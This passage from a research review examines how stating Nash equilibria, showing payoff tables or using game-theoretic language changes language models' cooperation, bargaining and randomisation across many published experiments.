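In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in four single-round social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told them to maximise their own points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (run both with and without reasoning) consistently defected, in most cases 100% of the time. The one older model, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time, except in a three-player public goods game, where it did not contribute about 80% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the six model configurations averaged 0.07.

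The finding that models defect even without reasoning rests only on Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off, which had to answer with a decision alone. Qwen3-30B is not a reasoning model, but its prompt still asked for a chain of thought. The broader pattern of defection also appears in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), where eight of the nine models defected essentially every time in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The exception was again GPT-4o.

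Stating the equilibrium can therefore hardly move the models' play closer to it in such games. It could conceivably make the models defect less, for example by drawing attention to how poor the outcome is, but Tewolde and colleagues did not test that.

GPT-4o could play closer to the equilibrium, but ignorance of the equilibrium may not be why it falls short. In some cases it recognised that an action was dominant and still randomised to "stay unpredictable". The prompt also matters, since in Hua and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma both GPT-4o players defected in nine trials out of ten.

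Models have more room to differ when a game is repeated. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Telling a model the equilibrium could also help in games that are harder to solve. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that reasoning models could work out the equilibrium of analytically clear games but struggled when they had to infer what another player was thinking. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), ten models played against an exact equilibrium strategy in 27 solved games. None beat it, and the three weakest lost almost a chip per deal. However, one model chose an equilibrium action almost everywhere without help, so even in these games the benefit of being told the equilibrium depends on the model.

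### Walking a model through the calculation

In 2024, Hua and colleagues tried to improve play by giving models a method for finding the equilibrium. Following their workflow, the model worked out the opponent's best response to each of its own actions, then its own best response to each of the opponent's. It summarised the results as a strategy, looking for a pair of actions that are best responses to each other. In games where the players move in turn, the model reasoned backward from the last move. The workflow then added the resulting strategy to the prompt at each later step, so the model was reading something like an equilibrium statement that it had written itself.

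They ran ten trials per game. Here is how often the players reached an equilibrium without the workflow and then with it, for five of the ten games:

| Game | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 100% → 100% | 90% → 100% | 90% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Stag Hunt | 60% → 100% | 80% → 100% | 90% → 100% | 40% → 100% |
| Two competing firms | 30% → 100% | 20% → 50% | 10% → 60% | 70% → 30% |
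| Three-stage game | 0% → 60% | 0% → 90% | 10% → 70% | 100% → 100% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 30% → 30% | 20% → 30% | 60% → 40% | 50% → 50% |

The models already played the Prisoner's Dilemma almost as well as they could without the workflow. It helped the three models other than o1 a great deal in the game between firms, which has six possible actions per player, and in the three-stage game, where a player has to think several moves ahead. It helped little in Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to meet but prefer different events. That game has two equilibria in which they meet, and a player who finds both still doesn't know which to choose. Hua and colleagues could not explain why o1 did worse in the game between firms, because they had no access to its reasoning.

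The Prisoner's Dilemma changed once the players could talk. Without the workflow, four rounds of messages before the move cut mutual defection to none of the ten trials for either Claude model and one of ten for GPT-4o. The players mostly cooperated instead. With the workflow and the same four rounds of messages, both players defected in nine or ten trials out of ten. (o1 defected almost always in either case.)

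The models started far from the equilibrium here, and the workflow moved them nearly all the way to it. Hua and colleagues count this as more rational play, but it mostly replaced an outcome worth 3 points to each player with one worth 1 point each. The result shows that game-theoretic help can undo cooperation that talking had produced. However, the workflow is a solution method, and a statement of the equilibrium alone might have less influence because it doesn't make the model work through the payoffs.

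### When only one player has the method

For bargaining, Hua and colleagues wrote a different workflow. Two players divide books, hats and balls, and each knows only its own values for the items. The workflow had the model estimate the other player's values, then propose the split that was best for itself among those where neither player would prefer the other's share. After each rejection, the model revised its estimate. The workflow did not aim for the textbook equilibrium, in which one player offers as little as possible and the other accepts.

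When both players used the workflow, they always reached an agreement. The combined score rose from 5.70 to 12.31 points for Claude 3 Opus and from 11.11 to 12.11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both of the higher scores are close to the best possible average of 12.48.

When only one player used the workflow, that player always finished with fewer points than its opponent, but using it could still raise the player's own score. GPT-4o, playing first, scored 3.66 to its opponent's 6.18, up from 2.80 when neither player used the workflow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also playing first, did worse with the workflow because a commitment to fair splits made it easier to exploit. Its score fell from 5.55 to 4.88, while its opponent's rose from 5.57 to 6.57.

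Hua and colleagues conclude that for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, choosing whether to use the workflow is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players refuse although both would gain if both used it. This conclusion depends on an apparent misprint. Their payoff matrix for the choice gives the second player 5.07 when it alone uses the workflow, but their results give 5.70, which agrees with the listed total. If 5.70 is correct, mutual refusal is not an equilibrium, because when the first player refuses, the second scores 5.70 by using the workflow and 5.57 by refusing. The difference is only 0.13 points, averaged over 44 negotiations, so the corrected result isn't secure either.

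### Letting a solver choose

A program can also do the whole calculation. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) treated a conversation as a game whose moves are instructions to the model about which day to propose for a meeting, what tone to take when trading fruit, or which style of argument to use in a debate. A solver computed an equilibrium over these instructions, and the chosen instruction went into the prompt. The comparison prompt contained the uninformative instruction "Any". The models, from Google's PaLM 2 family, were therefore following an instruction such as "use a submissive tone" and did not need to know that it came from an equilibrium.

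When both players started with "Any", a player who switched to the solver's instructions gained 0.106 on average in debates, which a language model scored as 0 or 1, and just under 0.04 in the other two settings. When both followed the solver, a player could gain an average of only 0.024 in debates and about 0.01 in the other settings by switching to something else. This shows only that play was hard to exploit for opponents choosing from the same short list of instructions. The models also did not always follow their instructions. In debates, a separate model recognised the requested style in 75 of 100 responses.

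More recent work uses solvers in two ways. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) turned a poker solver's numbers into written reasoning for language models, which cut the distance between the models' choices and the solver's from 0.211 to 0.100. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent for a competition in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion against people and other AI agents. Solvers chose the agent's moves, and a language model wrote only the accompanying messages.

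Strategies that were optimal in theory often lost to real opponents. In the persuasion game, a seller knows whether each product is good, and the buyer must decide whether to trust the seller's recommendation. Suppose half the products are good, a good one is worth $1.50 to the buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and the price is $1. In theory, the seller should recommend every good product and half of the bad ones. Two out of three recommended products are then good, so on average each is worth its $1 price and the buyer has no reason to refuse.

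That calculation assumes a buyer with no memory. Buyers in the competition remembered bluffs, and one discovered bluff could stop them buying for the rest of the game, which cost the seller more than the bluff had earned. Arnold limited bluffing in the first three rounds and stopped it after three refusals in a row. The agent finished 55th of 198 teams. In simulations, too, its scores fell as opponents departed further from the solvers' assumptions. An equilibrium strategy is a best response to opponents who play their part of the equilibrium, but it may be a poor response to other opponents.

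Other entrants in the competition gave the equilibrium a smaller role. The agent in *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) used theory as a safeguard and chose its actions based on how opponents had responded. The agent in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) based its demands on what other players in the same position had obtained, starting high and lowering them over time. It used the equilibrium only to set the lowest offer it would accept.

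## Payoff tables and game-theoretic language that lead to poor outcomes

Several experiments made a game's structure more explicit without naming its equilibrium. Researchers added payoffs to a story, removed the story, described a conflict in game-theoretic terms, or gave negotiators each other's exact values. These experiments are only indirect evidence about the effect of stating an equilibrium, because a model that reads a payoff table still has to find the equilibrium itself. But a table and a statement both draw attention to what each player gains by acting alone, so if a table leads to outcomes that are worse for everyone, a statement might too.

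### Adding numbers to a story

Cobben and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They started with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm, and had GPT-5.1 pick out the 604 that involve several parties making strategic choices. GPT-5.1 then turned these into scenarios for six standard two-player games, assigned payoffs between −10 and 10, and graded the scenarios. The 1,535 that passed include 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas and 379 games of Chicken.

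In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or accelerate their development, while a rival state faces the same choice. Before the model receives any numbers, the minister's account ranks all four outcomes without game-theoretic terms. Accelerating while the rival holds back is "my best outcome", holding back alone is "by far my worst case", and limits on both sides are better than an arms race. The model recommends a choice to each side separately, and the two recommendations together determine the outcome.

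When given only the story, 15 models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in an average of 61% of scenarios. The average was 77% in Chicken and 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where individual models ranged from 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Cobben and colleagues then added the numerical payoffs to the stories and compared 14 of the models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. The share of games that ended at an equilibrium rose by 7.7 percentage points, and the share that ended at the outcome with the highest total payoff fell by 10.6 points. These changes are unlikely to be due to chance, because a model's overall score typically varied by only 1.6 points when they repeated the story-only version five times on a sample of scenarios.

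The models responded very differently. The GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B chose the welfare-maximising outcome 15 to 30 percentage points less often. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. Grok 4.1 Fast chose it more often, although it already cooperated so rarely in the Prisoner's Dilemma that its rate there could hardly fall.

The loss of welfare is more certain in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in Chicken. In all 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff by a clear margin. In Chicken, the outcome with the highest total depends on the exact payoffs GPT-5.1 chose. In 61% of those scenarios, mutual caution alone has the highest total. In 33% it ties with an outcome in which one side gives way, and in 6% its total is lower.

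### What a small shift costs

The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 shows how a modest change in wording could hurt both players. Suppose each player cooperates with probability *p*, independently of the other. Each can then expect

$$E(p) = 3p^2 + 0\cdot p(1-p) + 5(1-p)p + 1\cdot(1-p)^2 = 1 + 3p - p^2$$

When each player's probability of cooperating, *p*, falls from 0.6 to 0.5, each player's expected score falls from 2.44 points to 2.25. The chance that both cooperate falls from 36% to 25%, and the chance that both defect rises from 16% to 25%. These changes are about as large as the ones Cobben and colleagues measured, though their averages combine two games and models that reacted in different ways.

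If only one player's cooperation rate drops to 0.5 while the other's stays at 0.6, the less cooperative player expects 2.60 points and the other expects 2.10. A developer who tested the new wording against an unchanged opponent would see an improvement of 0.16 points. But if both players received the new wording, each would expect 0.19 points less than with the old wording.

### The same payoffs without a story

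In a third version, Cobben and colleagues removed the story and showed only a payoff matrix with actions called A and B. Both players now defected in 91.2% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, averaged over 14 models. The change was largest for the models that had cooperated most:

| Model | Both cooperate, story → matrix | Both defect, story → matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% → 0% | 1% → 100% |
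| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75% → 0% | 9% → 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% → 0% | 21% → 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% → 8% | 6% → 50% |
| GPT-4o | 79% → 29% | 5% → 30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% → 0% | 91% → 100% |

Adding numbers to the story hardly changed Claude 4.5 Sonnet's play, but removing the story made it stop cooperating altogether. Something in the story had kept it cooperating, even with the numbers present. Tewolde and colleagues likewise found near-constant defection when they gave recent models social dilemmas without a story.

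Without the story, equilibrium play fell by an average of 3 points in Chicken, 4 in Stag Hunt and 24 in Battle of the Sexes, but rose by 18 points in a pure coordination game, where the players only have to match. Unlike these games, the Prisoner's Dilemma has a dominant strategy. In Chicken, the equilibria that the benchmark counts require one player to stand firm and the other to give way, and two copies of a model that reason alike have no obvious way to decide which does which. The bare matrix seems to have made models choose a dominant action where there was one, rather than play equilibria in general.

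Llama 3.2 3B probably got its perfect score without any reasoning. It defected in every bare Prisoner's Dilemma, but it also failed every bare game in a control set called No Conflict, where one option is best for both players whatever the other does, though it had solved all of these games when they came with the story. In the coordination game, it matched its copy every time. The simplest explanation is that it always picked the action in the same list position, which happened to be defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The other models still solved at least 96% of the No Conflict games, so a fixed preference for one position can't explain their defection.

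### The reasoning that went with poor outcomes

Cobben and colleagues also examined 12,255 pieces of written reasoning from four models: Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, labelled the kinds of argument in each piece. Arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 percentage points more common when the outcome was poor than when it was the best available. Arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common with the best outcome, those about fairness to the worst-off party 13 points, and those about AI safety 10 points.

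Two human experts labelled 60 of the pieces without knowing the outcomes, and all the differences had the same direction in their labels. But the sample was small, and for one expert no single difference was statistically significant.

The association doesn't show that selfish reasoning caused the poor outcomes. The figures combine four models, and Claude 4.5 Opus both cooperated most and used the most arguments about total welfare, so part of the gap may reflect differences between Claude and the other models. A written argument may also justify a choice the model would have made anyway.

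Arguments that invoked an equilibrium or a dominant strategy formed a separate category. They were most common in Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which cooperated in three quarters of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, so a model that often reasons about equilibria evidently doesn't have to defect often. However, the frequency of these arguments covers all six games, so we can't tell from it how often the model named defection as dominant and then rejected it.

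### Four players with assigned roles

Explicit payoffs can also lead models away from a good equilibrium. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four copies of a model play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each chose between two actions, such as polluting or investing in clean production. In 41 of the 53 scenarios, it is an equilibrium for all four to choose the green action. In the other 12, set in economic crises, the equilibrium is for the industrialist to pollute, the government not to regulate, the activist not to campaign and the citizen to buy cheap goods. Manoranjan and Gaikwad call this outcome the tragedy of the commons.

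They varied two parts of the prompt. The players either received a persona, a short description of their role's motives, or did not. They also either saw the payoffs for all 16 combinations of actions or had to infer them from the story. This is how often the four players reached an equilibrium:

| Model and scenarios | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
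|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, green | 89.3% | 74.6% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, green | 95.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Mistral 7B, green | 100% | 90.2% | 98.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, green | 100% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, crisis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, crisis | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% | 65.0% |

Mistral and Llama never reached an equilibrium in the crisis scenarios. The Qwen models regularly reached one only when the prompt included the payoffs and assigned no persona. This looks like play that follows incentives when no persona interferes.

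The green scenarios rule out that simple explanation. With no persona in either case, showing the payoffs cut Qwen2.5 32B's equilibrium rate from 96.1% with the story alone to 16.6%, even though a player who wanted points had no reason to abandon the green equilibrium. One possible reason is that a table with 16 rows and four payoffs in each is hard for a small model to read.

The drop in this measure may overstate how much individual players' choices changed, because a run misses the equilibrium if even one of the four players departs from it. If each player independently chose the green action 64% of the time, all four would do so in about 17% of runs.

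In the crisis scenarios, showing the payoffs eliminated the cooperative outcome, in which all four players chose green, for every model. When the payoffs were hidden, this outcome occurred in 15% to 58% of runs, depending on the model and persona. It disappeared even for Llama and Mistral, which never reached an equilibrium. Some of the paper's outcome counts are inconsistent with each other, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

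One of Manoranjan and Gaikwad's headline figures is impossible under their own definitions. They report that 88.6% of the equilibria Qwen2.5 32B reached with payoffs shown and no persona were tragedies. But 34 of those 88 equilibria were in the green scenarios, where the tragedy is by definition not an equilibrium, so at most the 54 in the crisis scenarios (61%) could have been tragedies.

The prompts for players without a persona included the sentence "You are a player in a strategic game" and an instruction to choose based on the payoffs. Removing the persona therefore also added game-theoretic language, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. The appendix describes a further instruction to identify a Nash equilibrium when the payoffs were visible, but the printed prompts don't include it. If the models did receive it, the result would be evidence about asking for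 an equilibrium, not just about showing payoffs.

It is also unclear how harmful the "tragedy" was in points. In the one payoff table that Manoranjan and Gaikwad print, the industrialist earns 15 in the tragedy and 3 in the green outcome, so the scenario is not strictly a social dilemma. The harm is in the story, which describes pollution and neglected regulation, and the industrialist's payoffs don't reflect it.

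### Strategies written in game-theoretic language

Game-theoretic wording might also affect a model that designs a strategy in advance. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (January 2025), Willis, Du and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma. For each style of prompt, they requested 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies from each model, and GPT-4o turned the strategies into programs.

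The standard prompt used by Willis and colleagues described the game directly. Their alternative, Prose, began with a story, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, that had the same incentives but no game-theoretic language. The model wrote a plan for the story, then read about the game and adapted the plan to it. Willis and colleagues noticed that the models often recognised the structure anyway and produced strategies from game theory.

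To see which attitudes would spread, they simulated populations of 12 players. Every player met every other, and players with higher total payoffs were more likely to be copied in place of a randomly chosen one. This continued until all 12 had the same attitude. In half of the simulations, each intended move had a 10% chance of flipping to the other action. The table gives the share of GPT-4o populations that became entirely aggressive:

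| Aggressive players at the start | Random errors | Standard prompt | Prose prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 12 | No | 66% | 35% |
| 8 of 12 | Yes | 59% | 60% |
| 4 of 12 | No | 14% | 13% |
| 4 of 12 | Yes | 16% | 23% |

The wording made a large difference in only one of the four settings, where most players started out aggressive and made no errors. With the standard prompt, an aggressive player earned 1.81 points per round against an aggressive opponent, while a cooperative player earned 1.55, so cooperation could not easily spread even though two cooperative players earned 3.00 each. With the Prose prompt, the aggressive player earned 1.65 and the cooperative one 2.08, so cooperative players did better even among aggressive ones.

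This resembles a population-level social dilemma, because aggression was stable once it was common and everyone would have been better off without it. But the standard wording did not give aggression an advantage. If attitude did not affect success, a group that began as two thirds of the population would take over about 67% of the time, and the observed rate was 66%. The Prose wording put aggression at a disadvantage.

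For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, avoiding game-theoretic language helped only when there were errors and a player had to decide whether a defection was an accident. Without errors, two of its cooperative strategies earned 2.99 points each with the standard prompt and 2.64 with Prose. With errors, they earned 2.07 with the standard prompt and 2.51 with Prose.

Willis and colleagues drew all their simulated matches from fixed sets of 25 strategies per attitude, so running the simulation 100 times does not show whether a new set of strategies would give the same result. Because the prompts asked for a particular attitude, the study measures how well aggressive strategies perform, not how likely a model is to choose aggression unprompted.

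### Showing negotiators each other's values

In *Who Should Know What?* (November 2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested ten recent models in trade, bargaining and auctions. They told every agent to maximise its own gains and varied only how much it knew about the others' payoffs. In the trading game, two agents exchanged goods after learning either how the other ranked the goods (coarse information) or exactly how much the other valued each one (full information).

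Full information lowered the total gains from trade for some models, such as GPT-6 Sol (from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum), and raised them for others, such as Claude Sonnet 5 (from 72.1% to 85.6%). With full information, GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers that increased its own gain but reduced the total. In markets that gave the second agent more opportunity to make such counteroffers, that agent gained 11.1 percentage points and the first agent lost 22.5 points.

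Bargaining can be compared more closely with equilibrium play. A seller and a buyer negotiated over one item, and in the shortest version one side made a single offer that the other could only accept or refuse. If both sides know what the item is worth to each of them and care only about money, the side that makes the offer gets nearly all the gain from the trade in the textbook equilibrium.

GPT-5.1 moved toward that equilibrium when it saw the exact values, even though nobody had told it what the equilibrium was. Sellers who made the offer received 68.8% of the gains in completed deals with coarse information, which revealed only whether a profitable deal existed, and 97.3% with full information. For sellers who had to respond to an offer, the share fell from 27.4% to 0.4%.

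Whether this counts as a poor outcome depends on the measure. The price divides a fixed gain between the two sides, so a lopsided deal creates as much total welfare as an even one. When GPT-5.1's agents could exchange four messages, full information raised their agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%, which probably increased total welfare. But the deals became much less equal. Erdogan and colleagues score a deal in which one side receives a share *s* of the gains as 4*s*(1 − *s*), so an even split scores 1. The score comes from John Nash's bargaining theory, not from Nash equilibrium. GPT-5.1's average score among completed deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24.

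Grok 4.7 showed the same pattern in six-message negotiations. With full information, it always reached agreement, up from 80% of the time, but its average score for completed deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. A deal that scores 0.17 splits the gains about 96 to 4.

In the auctions, full information reduced the total gains from trade. Three buyers and three sellers submitted prices at the same time, and a buyer and seller traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. The share of possible gains that Claude Opus 5.5 realised fell from 94.6% to 64.1%, and Grok 4.7's fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. The auction still paired buyers and sellers who could have profited from trading, but the buyers bid less than the sellers asked.

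Suppose an item costs a seller 40 and is worth 100 to a buyer. Any price between 40 and 100 that both submit is an equilibrium, because if either side alone held out for a better price, there would be no trade. If both try for a larger share, with the seller asking 80 and the buyer bidding 60, they don't trade and both earn nothing. This is not an equilibrium, because either could have earned 20 by accepting the other's price. Full information made sellers ask for more above their costs in all ten models, and made buyers bid further below their values in nine.

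### Why explicit payoffs might change play

*A payoff table may create a self-interested frame.* It could turn a minister's decision about autonomous weapons into a matter of scoring points, which would explain why arguments about maximising one's own payoff were associated with poor outcomes. Framing affects people too. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had students play the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under different names. About two thirds cooperated at the start when it was called the "Community Game", but only about one third did when it was called the "Wall Street Game". The payoffs were identical, so the name must have changed how the students understood the situation or what they expected of each other. Neutral action labels had a comparably large effect on the models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested.

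Framing cannot explain everything, however. Erdogan and colleagues gave their agents the same self-interested instructions in every condition, but the agents behaved differently when they saw more of the payoffs. With that information, the agents could tell how much they could demand.

An explicit game may also prompt the model to recall the textbook answer. As a human comparison, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, found that economics majors defected about 60% of the time in a Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 39% for other students. The difference does not show that the majors had learned to defect, since more self-interested people may choose to study economics.

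Recall of textbook answers could explain the contrast between bare Prisoner's Dilemmas, which have one such answer, and Chicken, which has several. But so could working out the dominant strategy from the numbers. Models can also recognise a game without numbers. In one of Cobben and colleagues' examples, a story about hospitals choosing a technical standard, Claude 4.5 Sonnet began its reasoning with "This is a classic coordination game scenario". If models already recognise the game in the story, recall alone does not explain why adding numbers changes their choices.

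*The numbers may also help models understand the payoffs.* This is a weak explanation for the strongest models in the benchmark, because the stories already gave the ranking of the outcomes. In Cobben and colleagues' test of understanding, GPT-5.2 correctly classified 96% of the games and found the equilibrium in 87%, yet it was among the models that became less cooperative when they saw the numbers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B found the equilibrium only about half the time and were also the two models that often failed to defect in the bare Prisoner's Dilemma. But the link between finding the equilibrium and defecting is loose, since GPT-5 Nano found it 35% of the time and still defected in almost every bare game.

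Understanding matters more when the problem is harder. When Erdogan and colleagues increased the number of goods from two to ten, full information raised total gains for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged. In bargaining, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a money-losing deal in 5.6% of negotiations with coarse information and in none with full information.

These explanations lead to different predictions about the effect of stating the equilibrium. If payoff tables work mainly by improving understanding, the statement should not change how a model plays when it can already solve the game. If they work by making the situation look like a contest for points, the statement could reduce cooperation even in a model that knows the equilibrium. One could test this by adding "The Nash equilibrium is for both states to accelerate" to the defence minister's story. Claude 4.5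 Opus nearly always cooperated in such stories, so its cooperation rate would have plenty of room to fall.

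## Stating an equilibrium that requires randomising

The sentence "The Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect" specifies an action, so a model that follows it only has to choose that action. When the equilibrium is a mixed strategy, the sentence gives probabilities instead. The model then has to both adopt randomising as its strategy and produce choices with the right probabilities.

### A horse race with a random choice on offer

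Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, tested the first step by doing the second step for the model. The game comes from a Chinese story in which the general Tian Ji beats a king whose horses are faster by running his slowest horse against the king's fastest. In Yang's version, two players each have seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7. In each of seven rounds, both players pick an unused horse at the same time. The faster horse earns a point, and a tie earns each player half a point. The player with more points at the end wins the tournament.

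The equilibrium is to pick at random, with equal probability, among the remaining horses. Yang confirmed this numerically, and a short argument also shows it. If one player runs its horses in random order, every pairing of the two teams is equally likely, whatever order the other chooses. All orders therefore do equally well on average, so neither player gains by switching from random order.

In each round, software drew one of the model's remaining horses at random and showed it only to that model. The model could take this horse or pick another. One version of the prompt included the story and encouraged clever strategies, a second gave only the rules, and a third stated that picking uniformly at random is the Nash equilibrium. Comparing the second and third nearly isolates the effect of stating the equilibrium, but the paper describes the prompts without printing them, so they may differ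 in other ways.

Yang tested five models from early 2025, classing GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash (with reasoning off) as strong, and GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro as weak. When the prompt stated the equilibrium, the strong models took the random horse more often, especially against each other. The weak models rarely took the random horse, whichever prompt they were given.

### Scoring the decision to randomise

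Yang measured this with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the same choices. Under the first hypothesis, the model wants to randomise and usually takes the horse on offer. Under the second, it ignores the offer and matches it only by chance. With *n* horses left, the second hypothesis gives every horse a probability of 1/*n*. The first gives

$$P(\text{offered horse}) = 1-\frac{n-1}{n}\,\eta, \qquad P(\text{each other horse}) = \frac{\eta}{n}$$

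Here $\eta$ is the probability that a model intending to randomise declines the offer and chooses for itself. Yang assumed $\eta = 0.4$.

In the first round, which has seven horses, the offered horse has a probability of 0.657 under the first hypothesis and 0.143 under the second. If the model takes it, the score rises by the natural logarithm of their ratio, 4.6, which is about 1.53. Each other horse has probabilities of 0.057 and 0.143, a ratio of 0.4, so picking one lowers the score by about 0.92. The scores for all rounds add up to the log Bayes factor for the tournament. The last round adds nothing, because only one horse is left. A model that takes every offer scores about 6.4, while one that ignores the offers averages about −2.6.

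A low score shows that a model didn't use the offers, but not that it was predictable. A model that mixed well by its own method would score as low as one that always ran its fastest horse first. Doubao was predictable, since its replies show that it kept running its fastest horse early and never adapted. A high score is also ambiguous. The model may have understood why randomising protects it, or it may simply have taken a suggestion that fitted the sentence in the prompt.

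The sample is small, with ten tournaments per pair of models for each prompt and 60 informative choices per player. The tournaments ran in sequence so that the models could adapt to each other. Yang presents the results mainly as figures and reports no significance tests. The experiment is good evidence that some models can act on a stated mixed equilibrium when randomising takes no effort, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

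In one reply to the story prompt, o4-mini first guessed correctly that random play was the equilibrium, then began to suspect that the best strategy was more complicated. Stating the equilibrium might help a model in that position by confirming its first guess.

### When leaving the equilibrium is sound

The strong models took the random horse less often against weak opponents, which was not necessarily a mistake. If an opponent always runs its horses from fastest to slowest, a player can run its slowest horse first and then the rest from fastest to slowest. That player loses the first race and wins the other six, while a random order would average only 3.5 points out of 7.

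Playing the horses in random order, the equilibrium strategy in this game, breaks even on average against any opponent. Yang found that the stronger models consistently beat the weaker ones, which would be unlikely if they had played a random horse every time.

A player who departs from the equilibrium risks becoming predictable in turn. An opponent who has learned to expect the slowest horse first can beat it with their own second slowest and save the faster ones. How far a player should depart therefore depends on how sure they are of the opponent's pattern and on whether the opponent can learn.

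### The same advice without a random choice

Telling a model to randomise achieves much less when the model has to supply the randomness itself. In *Playing games with Large language models*, Vidler and Walsh (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o-mini play Rock Paper Scissors, answering with a single letter. The equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time. With one prompt, the copies chose rock 75% of the time. This rose to 90% when the prompt told them to choose randomly, and was 87% when it also said "The optimal strategy is to randomise your selection of R,P,S".

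The added sentence did slightly more when the copies played 100 rounds and saw a record of earlier ones. Rock fell from 57% to 49% and scissors rose from 7% to 18%, which is still far from an even mix. The sentence describes randomising as optimal but doesn't mention an equilibrium, so the result is evidence about closely related wording.

The same model did respond when the statement named an action. Vidler and Walsh also ran a Prisoner's Dilemma with and without the sentence "The Nash equilibrium for the game is mutual defection." Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's comparison is therefore not the only one of its kind in a social dilemma, and Vidler and Walsh found an effect. In 100 single-round games in each condition, the copies defected in 7 of 200 moves without the sentence and in 26 of 200 with it, a difference unlikely to be chance. Both players still cooperated in 76% of the games with the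 sentence, down from 93% without it.

Over 100 rounds, both copies always cooperated without the sentence, and both defected in 99 rounds with it. But the totals are consistent with a single 100-round game for each prompt, and one early defection can set off all the rest, so this result is weaker evidence of the sentence's effect than the single-round games. Two differences may explain why Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found no effect. Their sentence went on to praise mutual cooperation, while this one named only the equilibrium. Defecting against a cooperator also earned 10 points here, compared with 5 in their game.

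An older experiment shows that a model can state a mixed equilibrium correctly and still fail to play it. Silva (2024), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, asked Mistral v0.3, a small open model, for the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, and it correctly answered 50/50. But when it played, it chose heads in 77.9% of 1,000 runs, and in 81.6% when the prompt told it to play according to the equilibrium. In Rock Paper Scissors, the same instruction moved the model from splitting its choices between rock and scissors to choosing scissors about 75% of the time.

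Silva then asked the model to make its choice in Python code. The model wrote a short program that picked heads or tails with equal probability, which plays the equilibrium correctly when run. In a modified game, the other player earned 7 points for a match on heads, so the model should have chosen heads only one time in five, but its program still chose heads half the time. Stating the equilibrium could have given the model the correct probability.

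### Following a prescribed probability

Foster tested the second step by itself, using the prompt that involves no game and only prescribes how often to choose each of two letters. He tested nine probabilities, from 1% to 99%. The model made each choice in a new conversation, so the frequencies over many conversations show how closely it followed the instruction.

When the six models reasoned but had no random-number tool, they almost always chose the more likely letter if the two probabilities differed. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B did so every time. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 decisions, compared with about 166 if it had followed the instruction. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose it in 46 of 3,840, compared with an expected 666.

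At 50%, neither option was more likely than the other, and other habits determined the models' choices. Nemotron chose the letter that the instruction named first 90% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 84%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 63%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 51% is close to the stated 50% only because it averages 35% when that letter came first in the list of options and 67% when it came second.

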